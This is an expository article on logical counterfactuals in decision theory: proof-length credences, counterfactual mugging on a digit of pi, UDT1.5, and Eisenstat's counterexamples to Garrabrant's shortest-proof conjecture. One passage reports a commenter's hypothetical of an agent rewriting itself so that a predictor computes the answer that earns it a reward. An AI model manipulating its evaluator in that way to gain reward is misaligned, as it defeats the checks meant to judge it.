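Slepnev's formula uses one proof length for each conditional, while the random process counts every valid proof. The two give the same credences if each conditional has only one proof, as in the five-and-ten table. But 1,024 spurious proofs of 30 bits have the same total weight as one natural proof of 20 bits, so with that many spurious proofs, taking the $10 is worth 5 instead of 9.99.

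Anyone can pad a proof with irrelevant lines. If padding increases the weight of both conflicting conditionals by the same factor, their relative weights don't change. But the factors may differ, because a longer proof has more places to insert a line and often more ways to order its steps. There is also no general reason why natural and spurious conditionals should have equally many proofs. One could count only the shortest proof of each, but the result would no longer be the chance of drawing an arrow.

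The credences also depend on the exact form of the statements. To find the credence that the payoff is at least 5, one has to add the credences for 5 and 10. Sampling proofs of "A()=10 → U() is at least 5" directly might give a different number, because this sentence has its own proofs.

*Counterfactual Induction* shows that values based on proof lengths do not always fit a probability distribution. In its example, exactly one of four events occurs, and the statement that it belongs to a given set has a value of about 1/2, whether the set contains one, two or three events. The values for the four sets of three events therefore sum to about 2. Under any probability distribution they would sum to 3, because each event belongs to three of those sets. Slepnev's credences avoid this problem only because they cover a single list of exact payoffs.

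### Actions with no relevant proof

If PA proves no payoff for an action, there are no arrows to count, so the credence is undefined (0/0). In principle, this never happens if both programs halt. It can happen if the agent uses a halting oracle and PA settles neither whether the agent takes the action nor what the payoff would be. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* later proposed a measure based on shortest proofs. That measure is also undefined for statements the axioms leave undecided, although a limit over longer and longer searches would assign them 0.5.

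The result is worse if PA proves a spurious payoff but not the natural one, as with the programs in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. All the arrows then end at the spurious payoff, which gets credence 1.

With ordinary halting programs, the natural proof may exist but be too long to find, as with the $100 bet on the 10^100th digit of pi. The agent also cannot prove before it decides that it will decline the bet, so it finds no arrows from that action.

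An observer who runs the agent and sees it decline can prove both payoffs, but both proofs are spurious. They differ only in the number they contain, and 100 has seven binary digits while 0 has one. If each proof contains its number twice, the proof for $0 is 12 bits shorter and 4,096 times as likely to be sampled, so the bet seems to be worth about two cents instead of $10. Because PA gives only one answer about the digit, Slepnev and Christiano also drew proofs from theories that disagree about it. At least one of those theories must be inconsistent.

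## A bet on a digit of pi: weighting theories that contradict each other

A puzzle led Slepnev and Christiano to want theories that disagree about a digit of pi. In the puzzle, an agent seems to lose money by calculating the digit and acting on the answer. To profit, it has to keep giving weight to a mathematical claim it has disproved.

### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment about Omega, an honest and almost infallible predictor. In the original version, Omega tosses a fair coin. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which makes it a logical coin. With the amounts above and the millionth digit, the rules are:

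- If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100.
- If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

Omega appears, announces that the digit is even and asks for the money. The agent checks the calculation and finds that Omega is right. The agent gains nothing by paying now.

Before anyone has computed the digit, odd and even each have a credence of 1/2. A policy of paying is then worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0.

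In *should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), Slepnev turned this into a conflict between a program and its author. Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a successor, P, which will meet Omega and have all the computing power it needs. The AI receives whatever P earns. All that matters is whether P pays when asked, so writing P amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on digits of pi at even odds will accept by writing a P that pays. But P can compute the digit as easily as 2 + 2, so from its point of view Omega might as well be demanding $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

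UDT resolves the version with an ordinary coin by using its prior to choose a policy and keeping to it after seeing the coin. Doing the same for the digit would require logical updatelessness, which means judging policies by a fixed logical prior even after calculating the facts. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016) recalls another argument for the same conclusion, which came from Garrabrant. Omega has to simulate the agent to learn what it would do, so an agent that has just computed an even digit may be in a simulation where Omega has tampered with its arithmetic. If so, paying earns the real agent $10,000.

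### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

Slepnev had simplified the puzzle from one that Wei Dai posed a few days earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. It involves two agents, one of which wants only paperclips and the other only staples. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi and used its parity to decide which agent controls the universe and what the universe can produce:

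| Digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The digit is odd. The staple maximiser asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed in advance that the winner should hand it over. For the paperclip maximiser, that deal was worth 1/2 × 10^20 paperclips, compared with 1/2 × 10^10 without it. Now that it knows the digit, honouring the deal means getting no paperclips.

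Dai asked whether the paperclip maximiser, if it should hand over control, should also honour the deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. Dai also asked whether, if it should keep control, it was wrong to want the deal beforehand.

One commenter at first argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep control, because both agents know the digit, so the world where it is even has no value to either and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. Another participant asked what the paperclip maximiser should do if, before the maximiser could compute the digit, Omega had offered to replace it with an AI that would hand over control. Accepting seemed right. The first commenter then noticed that learning the digit makes the expected outcome worse whether it is odd or even, and said they no longer knew the answer. The deal also depends on whether the staple maximiser would have handed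 over control in the opposite case.

Dai's practical example was two people who are building an AI together and have to combine their goals. They could fix the weight of each goal now, before they know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they could have the AI work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more, but that may rule out a trade that both would prefer now.

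### One theory for each parity

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* uses the prior of the agent's creators, who lacked the computing power to calculate the digit. This prior assigns weights to theories that may be inconsistent. Two theories are enough for the mugging: PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", each with weight 1/2. Nobody can show which of them is inconsistent without calculating the digit.

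The agent gets its credences from random proofs, as it would with PA alone, but it now samples proofs from both theories. A short proof in the first theory shows that paying leads to −$100, and a short proof in the second shows that it leads to $10,000. Neither proof requires calculating the digit, because each theory's added axiom states the digit's parity. Weighting the two payoffs equally gives an average of $4,950.

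If the digit is even, the second theory also proves every other payoff, but those proofs must include the calculation of the digit and are very long. If the natural proof takes 1,000 bits and one that includes the calculation takes 100,000, the longer proof is 2^99,000 times less likely to come up. The second theory therefore gives sensible answers even though it is inconsistent.

The method in the workshop notes pools the proofs sampled from all the theories before calculating the credences, which gives more influence to theories with shorter relevant proofs. Suppose the proof of "paying leads to −$100" takes 1,000 bits and the proof of "paying leads to $10,000" takes 1,007, because it also covers Omega's prediction. The first proof is then 128 times as likely to be sampled, so paying is worth (10,000 − 128 × 100)/129, or about −$22. The agent refuses to pay, although both theories started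 with equal weight. Calculating the credences within each theory first and then averaging them would bring the value of paying back to $4,950.

Pooling the proofs also makes it dangerous to include a theory with an obvious contradiction, such as PA plus "2 + 2 = 5". Such a theory proves every payoff for every option in a few lines, so unless its weight is tiny, its proofs outweigh all the others and the options look alike. Slepnev claimed that the method works only "given a suitable prior", which must leave such theories out or give them almost no weight.

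### Choosing a program to run

A prior that never changes seems to create a new problem. Suppose someone offers the agent a straight bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and the agent has time to calculate the digit before answering. If the agent compares only accepting and declining, it values them at $4,950 and $0, so it accepts without calculating and loses $100 if the digit is even.

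Slepnev's remedy comes from UDT2, a proposal by Dai in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of the value to return. He called the result UDT1.5, to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The agent A() has a universe program U() and a probability distribution over theories T₁, T₂ and so on, some of which may be inconsistent.
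2. For each candidate program B, P(U()=u | A runs B) is the probability that a random valid proof from a random theory proves "if A runs B, then U()=u", given that it proves "if A runs B, then U()=something".
3. A() looks for a program B that approximately maximises the expected value of U() under these probabilities.
4. A() runs B() and returns its answer.

If the agent receives an observation, it passes the observation to B. The choice of B then determines what the agent does in every situation it might observe.

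Here is how three programs compare, with equal weight on the two theories:

| Program | Counterfactual mugging | Straight bet |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay, or always accept | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit; pay or accept only if it is odd | $0 | $5,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

In the straight bet, the second program wins $10,000 in the "odd" theory and loses nothing in the "even" theory. The agent can prove this without calculating the digit. In the "odd" theory, for instance, it proves that the program computes the digit, that the digit is odd, and that the program therefore accepts. So the agent runs the program, learns the real digit and bets accordingly. The extra $50 is the value of avoiding the loss.

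In the mugging, the same program refuses to pay when the digit is even, so Omega has no reason to reward it when the digit is odd. The agent instead pays, based on the same frozen prior that led it to calculate in the straight bet.

The second program is worth $0 on the assumption that Omega tests what it would do if the digit were even. If Omega merely ran the program, in the "odd" case it would compute an odd digit, pay in the simulation and collect the $10,000. It would pay nothing in the "even" case, so it would be worth $5,000.

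### What would the agent have done?

Omega's test is the least clear part of the puzzle. When the digit is odd, Omega has to decide what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. The commenter jacobt objected that this is undefined, since any agent that checked would have found that the digit was odd. Slepnev conceded that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it. Dai thought his bargaining problem avoided this difficulty, because one can describe the offer without saying how the staple maximiser would judge an impossible world.

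In 2009, Nesov proposed that Omega edits the agent's code. If the agent calls a procedure Pi(n) to compute the digit, Omega replaces the result with an even number and runs the rest of the program. Someone asked what would happen to an agent that is programmed to pay if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that the edit introduces no contradiction, because a program with a 7 where it used to compute an 8 is just a different program.

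This requires Omega to find every place where the digit enters the agent's reasoning. A commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying in decimal gives 38, but someone who multiplies in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", meaning that the question has an answer only after one locates the fact in a particular system. He thought the surgery would be much harder for "1 is odd" than for a distant digit of pi, but not different in principle.

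Another commenter concluded that the answer depends entirely on what Omega's source code computes, so there is no objective answer. An agent that knew this code and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself so that Omega computed the answer that earns the reward, so no decision algorithm could be stable under all such problems. The commenter saw no difficulty if Omega instead tests what the agent does when *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent on that input.

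The discussion in 2012 produced a rule that doesn't require surgery. Omega compares the proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". When the digit is odd, both sentences are true, and Omega uses the one with the shorter proof. If the agent simply pays whenever asked, the first sentence can be proved just by following the agent's code, while proving the second requires calculating the digit. Slepnev wrote that the idea seemed obvious in retrospect, since proof-based agents already use such a rule for their own actions.

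One participant doubted that the bet was fair. If the digit had a very short proof, the vacuous conditional might get the higher credence, and the agent would lose the reward through no fault of its own. The same participant wondered whether a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, since an agent would already have worked out an easier fact before making a commitment.

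A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) made this condition precise. The agent searches short proofs. Omega searches medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent, and pays out on an odd digit if it finds one that "the digit is even" implies "the agent pays". Settling the digit takes a long proof. The agent finds the payoffs of paying, −$100 and $10,000, and pays unless it can prove something better about refusing. It can't:

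1. To look better than paying, refusing would have to earn the $10,000 as well. Omega would need a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
2. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses.
3. Together, these give a proof of about medium length that the digit is odd.
4. The digit has no such proof, so the agent pays.

The commenter then found a serious flaw. Only an outsider knows that the digit is hard. As far as the agent can prove, the digit might have a medium-length proof, in which case Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that a whole class of proofs contains no contradiction, which it can't do. The agent pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to.

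Demski replied that an agent with credences could guess, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that a particular digit is hard to compute. The commenter accepted that this might work. The agent could then think for a short fixed time, choose the successor program that looked best and run it. This procedure is close to UDT1.5 but gets its credences from a different source.

### Caring about sentences

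A participant in the 2012 discussion called the idea a type error, arguing that sentences describe structures, such as the natural numbers or a physical universe, and that an agent should care about what happens in those structures. On this view, a prior might use sentences to pick out structures but should not be a prior over the sentences themselves.

The objection has some force against UDT1.5, because an inconsistent theory describes no structure. The weight on PA plus a false claim about the digit therefore can't be weight on a universe where the digit is different. In the discussion of *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski offered the possible answer that real logic fixes the facts, but an agent that can't compute them may pretend they come from a random process to make reasoning about them tractable. On this view, the two theories represent what the creators did not know, and the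 agent need not believe that any impossible world exists.

But this doesn't explain why the agent should keep using the record after it has learned the digit. One commenter argued that a digit differs from an ordinary coin because an agent that sees the coin only learns which possible world it is in, and all the worlds keep their value, whereas an agent that calculates the digit learns that some of those worlds were never possible. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should refuse Omega.

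In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the same change from the agent's point of view. An agent that doesn't know the digit trades off outcomes in one world against outcomes in the other, and in that sense cares about both. Once it knows the digit, it cares about only one. Because its goals will change in this way, the earlier agent has a reason to bind the later one. This explains why an agent would want to make itself updateless, but an agent that already knows the digit and has never bound itself needs another reason to pay.

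### How long to care about a refuted world

Slepnev found it startling that an agent should accept bargains on behalf of copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. A partial answer is that no one can mug the agent with facts its creators already knew, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that pi begins with a 3. Benson-Tilsen likewise sees no harm in building some logical facts into the prior at the start, because only facts learned later create a conflict.

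The prior also has to reflect how Omega picked its question. An Omega that searched for complicated false statements could collect $100 for each one and never pay out. Several commenters would pay only if Omega had chosen the digit by a fair process, such as tossing a physical coin to decide whether to reward odd or even. In that case, about half of all such agents receive $10,000.

Paying becomes harder to defend if the requests continue. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns a week later and asks again, based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the calculation is the same and an updateless agent pays again. At $100 a week, it has lost $5,200 after a year over a coin it saw land in the first week.

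Demski defends open-minded updatelessness, an approach that allows some changes to the probabilities without a full update on the evidence. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a summary page for this work, says that ordinary UDT in some sense doesn't learn, and that it suits well-defined problems to which the prior gave a high probability. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant made the related point that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

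### Looking for a better prior

In 2016, Demski doubted that the UDT1.5 prior had the properties he wanted, so he constructed another. Like his 2012 prior, it builds a theory at random from sampled sentences, but it uses a much weaker consistency test. The test covers only how "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves" combine in the sentences, along with the rule that whatever PA proves is true. A computer can always carry it out. Because the test doesn't depend on what the sentences mean arithmetically, a false statement about a digit's parity keeps a positive probability.

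When this agent learns that PA proves the digit is even, its credence in "the digit is even" becomes 1. This happens whether it finds the proof itself or trusts another computer's report of one. In a straight bet, it therefore acts like an agent that has updated on the proof. It acts differently only when something outside the situation depends on its action there, as Omega's payment does. A commenter asked why it conditions on the sentence being provable rather than on the sentence being true. Demski replied that an updateless agent does not simply trust what its future self will prove, and would remove a rule that forced it to. He had not shown that the credences become fully coherent as proofs accumulate. The agent also does not lose confidence in a sentence after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof.

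Benson-Tilsen later set out what such a prior needs. Computing it more precisely should not add new mathematical facts to it, but it has to reflect the consequences of policies, and the agent has to be able to learn from calculations by conditioning on them. The UDT1.5 prior nearly meets the first requirement. A longer search for proofs makes its estimates more exact, but a refutation of the false theory always keeps the tiny weight set by the refutation's length.

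A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical sentences through a kind of betting market, does not meet this requirement. Its traders calculate facts in the background, and the prices come to reflect them. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant concludes that it has no earlier prior for the agent to return to. His example is an agent that knows a secret bit, faces a predictor that doesn't, and can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But when the bit is 0, the agent sees no benefit in taking the $5, so it learns to take the $10 every time and never earns the reward. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who wants to hide strong hands has to accept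 some losses with weak ones.

One could run the inductor briefly and then commit to a policy, but Demski saw no principled way to decide when to stop. Suppose Omega bets on whether a large number is prime. A little thought reveals whether the number is divisible by 3, and more thought allows better tests. An agent that stops too early may choose a terrible policy because it hardly understands the problem. If it stops too late, it already knows the answer and refuses to pay.

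In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski suggests treating the mugging separately from problems where an updateless choice benefits the agent in the very situation it is in. In those problems, the better policy is objectively guaranteed to win however the probabilities shift. In the mugging, the whole gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, so the case for paying depends on the prior.

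His *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an agent that updates as usual, and the chosen policy maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. The result depends heavily on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both parities, paying Omega gains it $4,950. If "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses, paying loses "even" $100, so the bargain excludes paying. If Omega also offers a second mugging with the parities reversed, a policy of paying in both gains each hypothesis $9,900, so the bargain selects that policy.

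*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents "tile", meaning they keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. *Understanding Trust* instead gives basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. In *coherent care*, written while he was planning the next such theorem, Demski still defends the appeal of UDT but does not claim it is the perfect decision theory.

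## The shortest-proof conjecture and its counterexamples

An agent that samples proofs gives more credence to conditionals with shorter proofs. This is sensible only if short proofs tend to show what an action would really lead to. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant turned that assumption into a conjecture. Let φ be a supposition and ψ a possible consequence. According to the conjecture, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ would really follow if φ were true.

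Most participants thought this could not be right until they looked for a counterexample. After many failed attempts, they started calling it "The Trolljecture".

### Why spurious proofs do not refute it

Spurious proofs rarely provide counterexamples to the conjecture. A refutation of φ proves φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ equally well, so the conjecture's condition is rarely satisfied.

Suppose the shortest refutation of φ has 10,000 symbols. With an extra line or two, it proves either φ → ψ or φ → ¬ψ, so neither conditional needs a proof much longer than 10,000 symbols. Now suppose φ → ψ has a proof of only 200 symbols. Proofs of both conditionals together refute φ, so their combined length must be at least about 10,000 symbols. The shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ therefore has between roughly 9,800 and 10,000 symbols.

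So one conditional can have a much shorter proof than the other only if that proof is also much shorter than any refutation of φ. The conjecture therefore applies to conclusions that one can reach from φ long before one can refute φ. If PA cannot refute φ, every conditional from φ that PA proves meets this condition.

### What Garrabrant left informal

Garrabrant called "what would really follow" a "legitimate counterfactual consequence", a term that has no formal definition. He thought a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory, but he gave examples instead. One comes from computer science, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A computer that could quickly solve 3SAT, one of the problems in NP, could quickly solve all the others. "P equals NP" is therefore a legitimate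 consequence of "3SAT is in P", whether or not P equals NP. Similarly, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, even for someone who takes only one.

He also declined to define "much shorter", but suggested reading it as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample. A weaker version of the conjecture would say only that, for some computable function f, it holds whenever the longer proof has more than f(n) symbols, where n is the length of the shorter one. No single pair of sentences could refute that version, because a defender could always choose a faster-growing f.

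Garrabrant also deliberately left the proof system open. Suppose PA proves φ → ψ but not φ → ¬ψ, while a stronger theory has a very short proof of φ → ¬ψ, and that proof is why people think ψ would not follow. Garrabrant did not want such a case to count against the conjecture.

The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so it leaves many counterfactuals undecided. A commenter's example starts from the false equation 52 × 63 = 3,126. Subtracting 63 from both sides gives 51 × 63 = 3,063, which seems to follow from the supposition, while the existence of a map that needs five colours does not. But 52 × 63 is 3,276, so anyone can refute the supposition in a few lines and then prove any conditional that starts from it. The conjecture therefore does not apply, because no conditional has a proof much shorter than its rival's.

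### A payoff that depends on the consistency of arithmetic

Eisenstat soon found a counterexample. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it with two short programs:

```
U():
    if A() ≠ 1: return 5
    if PA is consistent: return 10
    else: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

The agent is a simplified version of proof-based UDT. Action 2 obviously pays 5, so the agent needs to know only whether action 1 pays more. PA is in fact consistent, and almost everyone who reads the universe program concludes that action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. To see why, reason within PA and suppose that A()=1:

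1. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
2. A successful search ends after finitely many steps, and PA can replay them. PA therefore also proves A()=1.
3. From these two results, PA proves U()=10.
4. After action 1, the universe program returns 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
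6. The universe program therefore returns 0.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, so it proves A()=1 → U()=0.

PA does not prove the natural conditional, A()=1 → U()=10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this out, because that would require proving its own consistency. The search therefore fails, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

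For the same reason, PA does not prove A()≠1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 does not depend on proving that the agent will not take action 1, unlike the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The chicken rule therefore does not help, since it applies only to actions that PA proves the agent will not take. Eisenstat's first version of the example used an agent with the chicken rule. Fallenstein pointed out that an earlier problem, in which action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent will not take it, is also a counterexample.

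If a missing proof counts as infinitely long, the conjecture's condition holds with ψ as U()=0. The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent, since action 1 pays 0 only if PA is inconsistent. Eisenstat thought people's intuitions about such a strange supposition might be weak, and that perhaps one should spread some probability over both payoffs. He still found it surprising that a notion of counterfactuals would make the less intuitive payoff certain.

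### When both conditionals are provable

One might object that the conjecture is not about comparing a proof with a missing proof. Eisenstat answered this objection by limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols. PA then proves both conditionals, but one proof is much longer than the other.

The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its proof only has to include the number n, so the proof's length grows in proportion to log n, roughly the number of digits in n. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion adds only six digits each time n appears.

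The natural conditional cannot have a proof of n symbols or fewer. If it had one, the agent would find it and take action 1. A proof in PA could then trace the agent's run and establish PA's consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent. PA does prove the natural conditional, but only with proofs longer than n symbols, which work through the whole search, show that the agent returns 2, and conclude that the conditional is vacuously true. If n is a trillion, the proof that action 1 yields 0 is far less than half as long as any of these.

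The bounded version also falls outside the wording of Garrabrant's exception, which covers conditionals that PA does not prove at all, but the reason for the exception may still apply. People believe that action 1 would yield 10 because they believe that PA is consistent, and with this belief added as an axiom, the natural conditional can be proved in a few lines. A defender could say that the conjecture gives the right answer once the proof system includes what people actually believe.

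### Reasoning from an action to its cause

Eisenstat located the mistake in the step from "A()=1" to "the agent's search succeeded". This inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, since the search determines the action. In a causal model, supposing an action means cutting its links to its causes, so the supposition can change only the action's effects. With the link from search to action cut, A()=1 gives no information about the search. Under this supposition, PA remains consistent and action 1 yields 10.

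Nobody knew a general way to make this cut. Cutting every link except those that start at the visible call to A() would repeat the mistake in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's program agent2() has to change along with A(). In the related Troll Bridge problem, a similar backwards inference leads an agent to refuse to cross a safe bridge.

A commenter partly defended the odd conclusion by suggesting that the agent might be reasoning consistently. On this reading, if the agent freely chose the risky action, its choice would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, so it would get nothing. The commenter mostly did not accept this defence, but thought it made the counterfactual slightly more legitimate.

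Eisenstat had considered a similar idea, that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. People know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but a reasoner limited to PA does not, so it might treat PA's consistency as something the agent's choice affects. He was not satisfied, because ignorance should leave the payoff of action 1 open. Instead, PA determines a single payoff and implies an unexpected link between the agent's choice and the consistency of arithmetic.

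### A score for axioms that may be inconsistent

Patrick LaVictoire revised the conjecture after discussing the problem with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. He made the supposition an axiom, along with other claims that people rely on, such as the consistency of PA. These axioms may contradict one another but can still be useful if the contradiction is hard to derive.

Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from the chosen axioms, or infinity if there is no proof. The score of φ is

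ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ))

If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and ¬φ takes 900, φ scores 900/1,000 = 0.9 and ¬φ scores 0.1. If the axioms are consistent and prove φ, φ scores 1.

Like Slepnev's weights for sampled proofs, the score favours the sentence with the shorter proof, but less strongly. If φ has a 20-bit proof and ¬φ a 30-bit one, the weights differ by a factor of 1,024, while the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Measuring every proof in bytes instead of bits doesn't change the scores, but a new format can change them if it lengthens one proof more than another.

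In the example about PA's consistency, the axioms for evaluating action 1 are PA, "PA is consistent" and A()=1. These contradict one another, since the consistency of PA implies that the agent takes action 2. Even so, U()=10 has a short proof, which only needs to apply the two added axioms to the universe program. The proof that U()=0 has to establish Gödel's theorem, show that the agent would take action 2 if PA were consistent, and use A()=1 to conclude that PA is inconsistent.

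If the proof of U()=10 takes 500 symbols and its shortest refutation takes 20,000, U()=10 scores 20,000/20,500, or about 0.98, and U()=0 scores about 0.02. LaVictoire added that he might have missed a much shorter proof of U()=0. A commenter noted that the contradiction is much easier to find if Gödel's theorem is already an axiom, as it might be for someone who uses the theorem often. If adding the theorem reduced the refutation to 1,500 symbols, the score of U()=10 would fall to 0.75, although the axioms would still prove the same sentences.

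The revised conjecture was that high scores identify the correct payoffs once the added axioms are strong enough. LaVictoire used a sequence of theories, each of which adds an axiom that the previous one is consistent. He limited the claim to agents and universes whose behaviour such axioms eventually settle. The score was meant for an outside observer, and he made no claims about an agent that used it to choose.

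### How far the scores behave like probabilities

The score would be of little use if an action could have two different payoffs that both scored close to 1. LaVictoire proved that this cannot happen as long as it is easy to show that the payoffs differ. Let N be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from the axioms, and let m be the length of the shortest proof that u and u′ are different numbers. Ignoring the few symbols it takes to join proofs together:

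1. Proofs of U()=u, U()=u′ and u ≠ u′ together make a contradiction, so their lengths add up to at least N.
2. At least one of the two payoffs therefore needs a proof of (N − m)/2 symbols or more.
3. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the refutation of that payoff needs at most N symbols.
4. Its score is therefore at most N / (N + (N − m)/2) = 2N/(3N − m).

When m is small compared with N, this limit is about 2/3, so at least one of the two payoffs scores no more than that.

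A simpler argument gives a stricter limit. Any proof of U()=u′ can be turned into a refutation of U()=u by adding a proof that u ≠ u′, which takes at most m more symbols. If the shortest proofs of U()=u and U()=u′ have d and d′ symbols, then U()=u scores at most (d′ + m)/(d + d′ + m) and U()=u′ scores at most (d + m)/(d + d′ + m). The two scores sum to at most 1 + m/(d + d′ + m), which is barely more than 1 when m is small compared with d + d′. With three payoffs the total can be larger. If all three have equally long proofs, and the shortest refutation of each goes through a proof of another, each scores about 1/2 and the total is about 3/2.

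Probabilities are also additive. The probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and θ" and "φ and not θ", because exactly one of these holds whenever φ does. LaVictoire showed that the scores approximately follow this rule if φ, θ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction. They can break it when all the proofs are long. His example has two sentences whose proofs have nothing to do with each other or with the contradiction. If the shortest contradiction takes 6,000 symbols, the lengths are roughly as follows:

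| Sentence | Proof | Refutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2/3 |
| φ and θ | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6/11 |
| φ and not θ | 6,000 | at least 2,000 | at least 1/4 |

Proving "φ and θ" requires a proof of φ and a 2,000-symbol proof of θ. "φ and not θ" is easier to refute, because a proof of θ refutes it. The scores of these two conjunctions add up to at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80, while φ scores only about 0.67. LaVictoire did not know whether this could be used to break his conjecture. *Counterfactual Induction*, which develops values based on proof length, allows errors in this direction and requires only that the value of "X or Y" be at most the sum of the values of X and Y.

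The scores also stay away from 0 and 1 when the axioms are inconsistent. If a contradiction can be proved in N symbols, any sentence can be proved in at most about N + 1, so every score lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is so long, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

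He also gave early set theory as an exception. Its axioms lead quickly to a contradiction, Russell's paradox, yet mathematicians reasoned with them mostly coherently because they had not noticed it. A commenter suggested measuring how long a particular reasoner would take to find each proof instead of the proof's length. Set theory before Russell would then get sensible scores, but different reasoners would disagree about what follows from the same supposition.

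Another reader asked how the score handles the "agent simulates predictor" problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a short enough proof that the agent will take one box. Supposing that the agent takes one box does not imply that such a proof exists. One participant guessed that a full box and an empty box would each score about 1/2. A commenter on the original conjecture had thought it easier to work on such problems directly, because they have at least a kind of winning result to aim for, while nobody has defined a correct counterfactual.

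### A payoff that depends on an unrelated hard sentence

Adding the consistency of PA gives the right answer in Eisenstat's first example because people already believe that PA is consistent. His next example uses a sentence X that is unrelated to the agent. Neither X nor its negation has a proof of fewer than L symbols, even with the added axiom that PA is sound.

```
U():
    if A() ≠ 1: return 5
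    if X is true: return 10
    else: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10" in fewer than L symbols: return 1
    else: return 2
```

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If its search had found a proof, PA could have proved from it that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, which would settle X without much more work.

An observer who wants to know what action 1 would have paid takes as axioms PA, "PA is sound" and A()=1. There is then a very short proof that the payoff is 10:

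1. Since A()=1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
2. PA is sound, so this conditional is true.
3. Since A()=1, it follows that U()=10.

The proof doesn't use X, so it works whether X is true, false or undecidable. A proof that U()=0 would also prove that X is false. Such a proof exists if the search is finite, because the axioms are inconsistent, but it should take at least about L symbols if X is unrelated to the decision. If the proof of U()=10 takes 500 symbols and its refutation takes a million, U()=10 scores more than 0.999.

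Suppose X is "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7". An agent that gives X a credence of 1/10 expects action 1 to pay 10 × 1/10 = 1, so it is right to take action 2, which is certain to pay 5. According to the scores, however, the agent has given up a payoff of 10.

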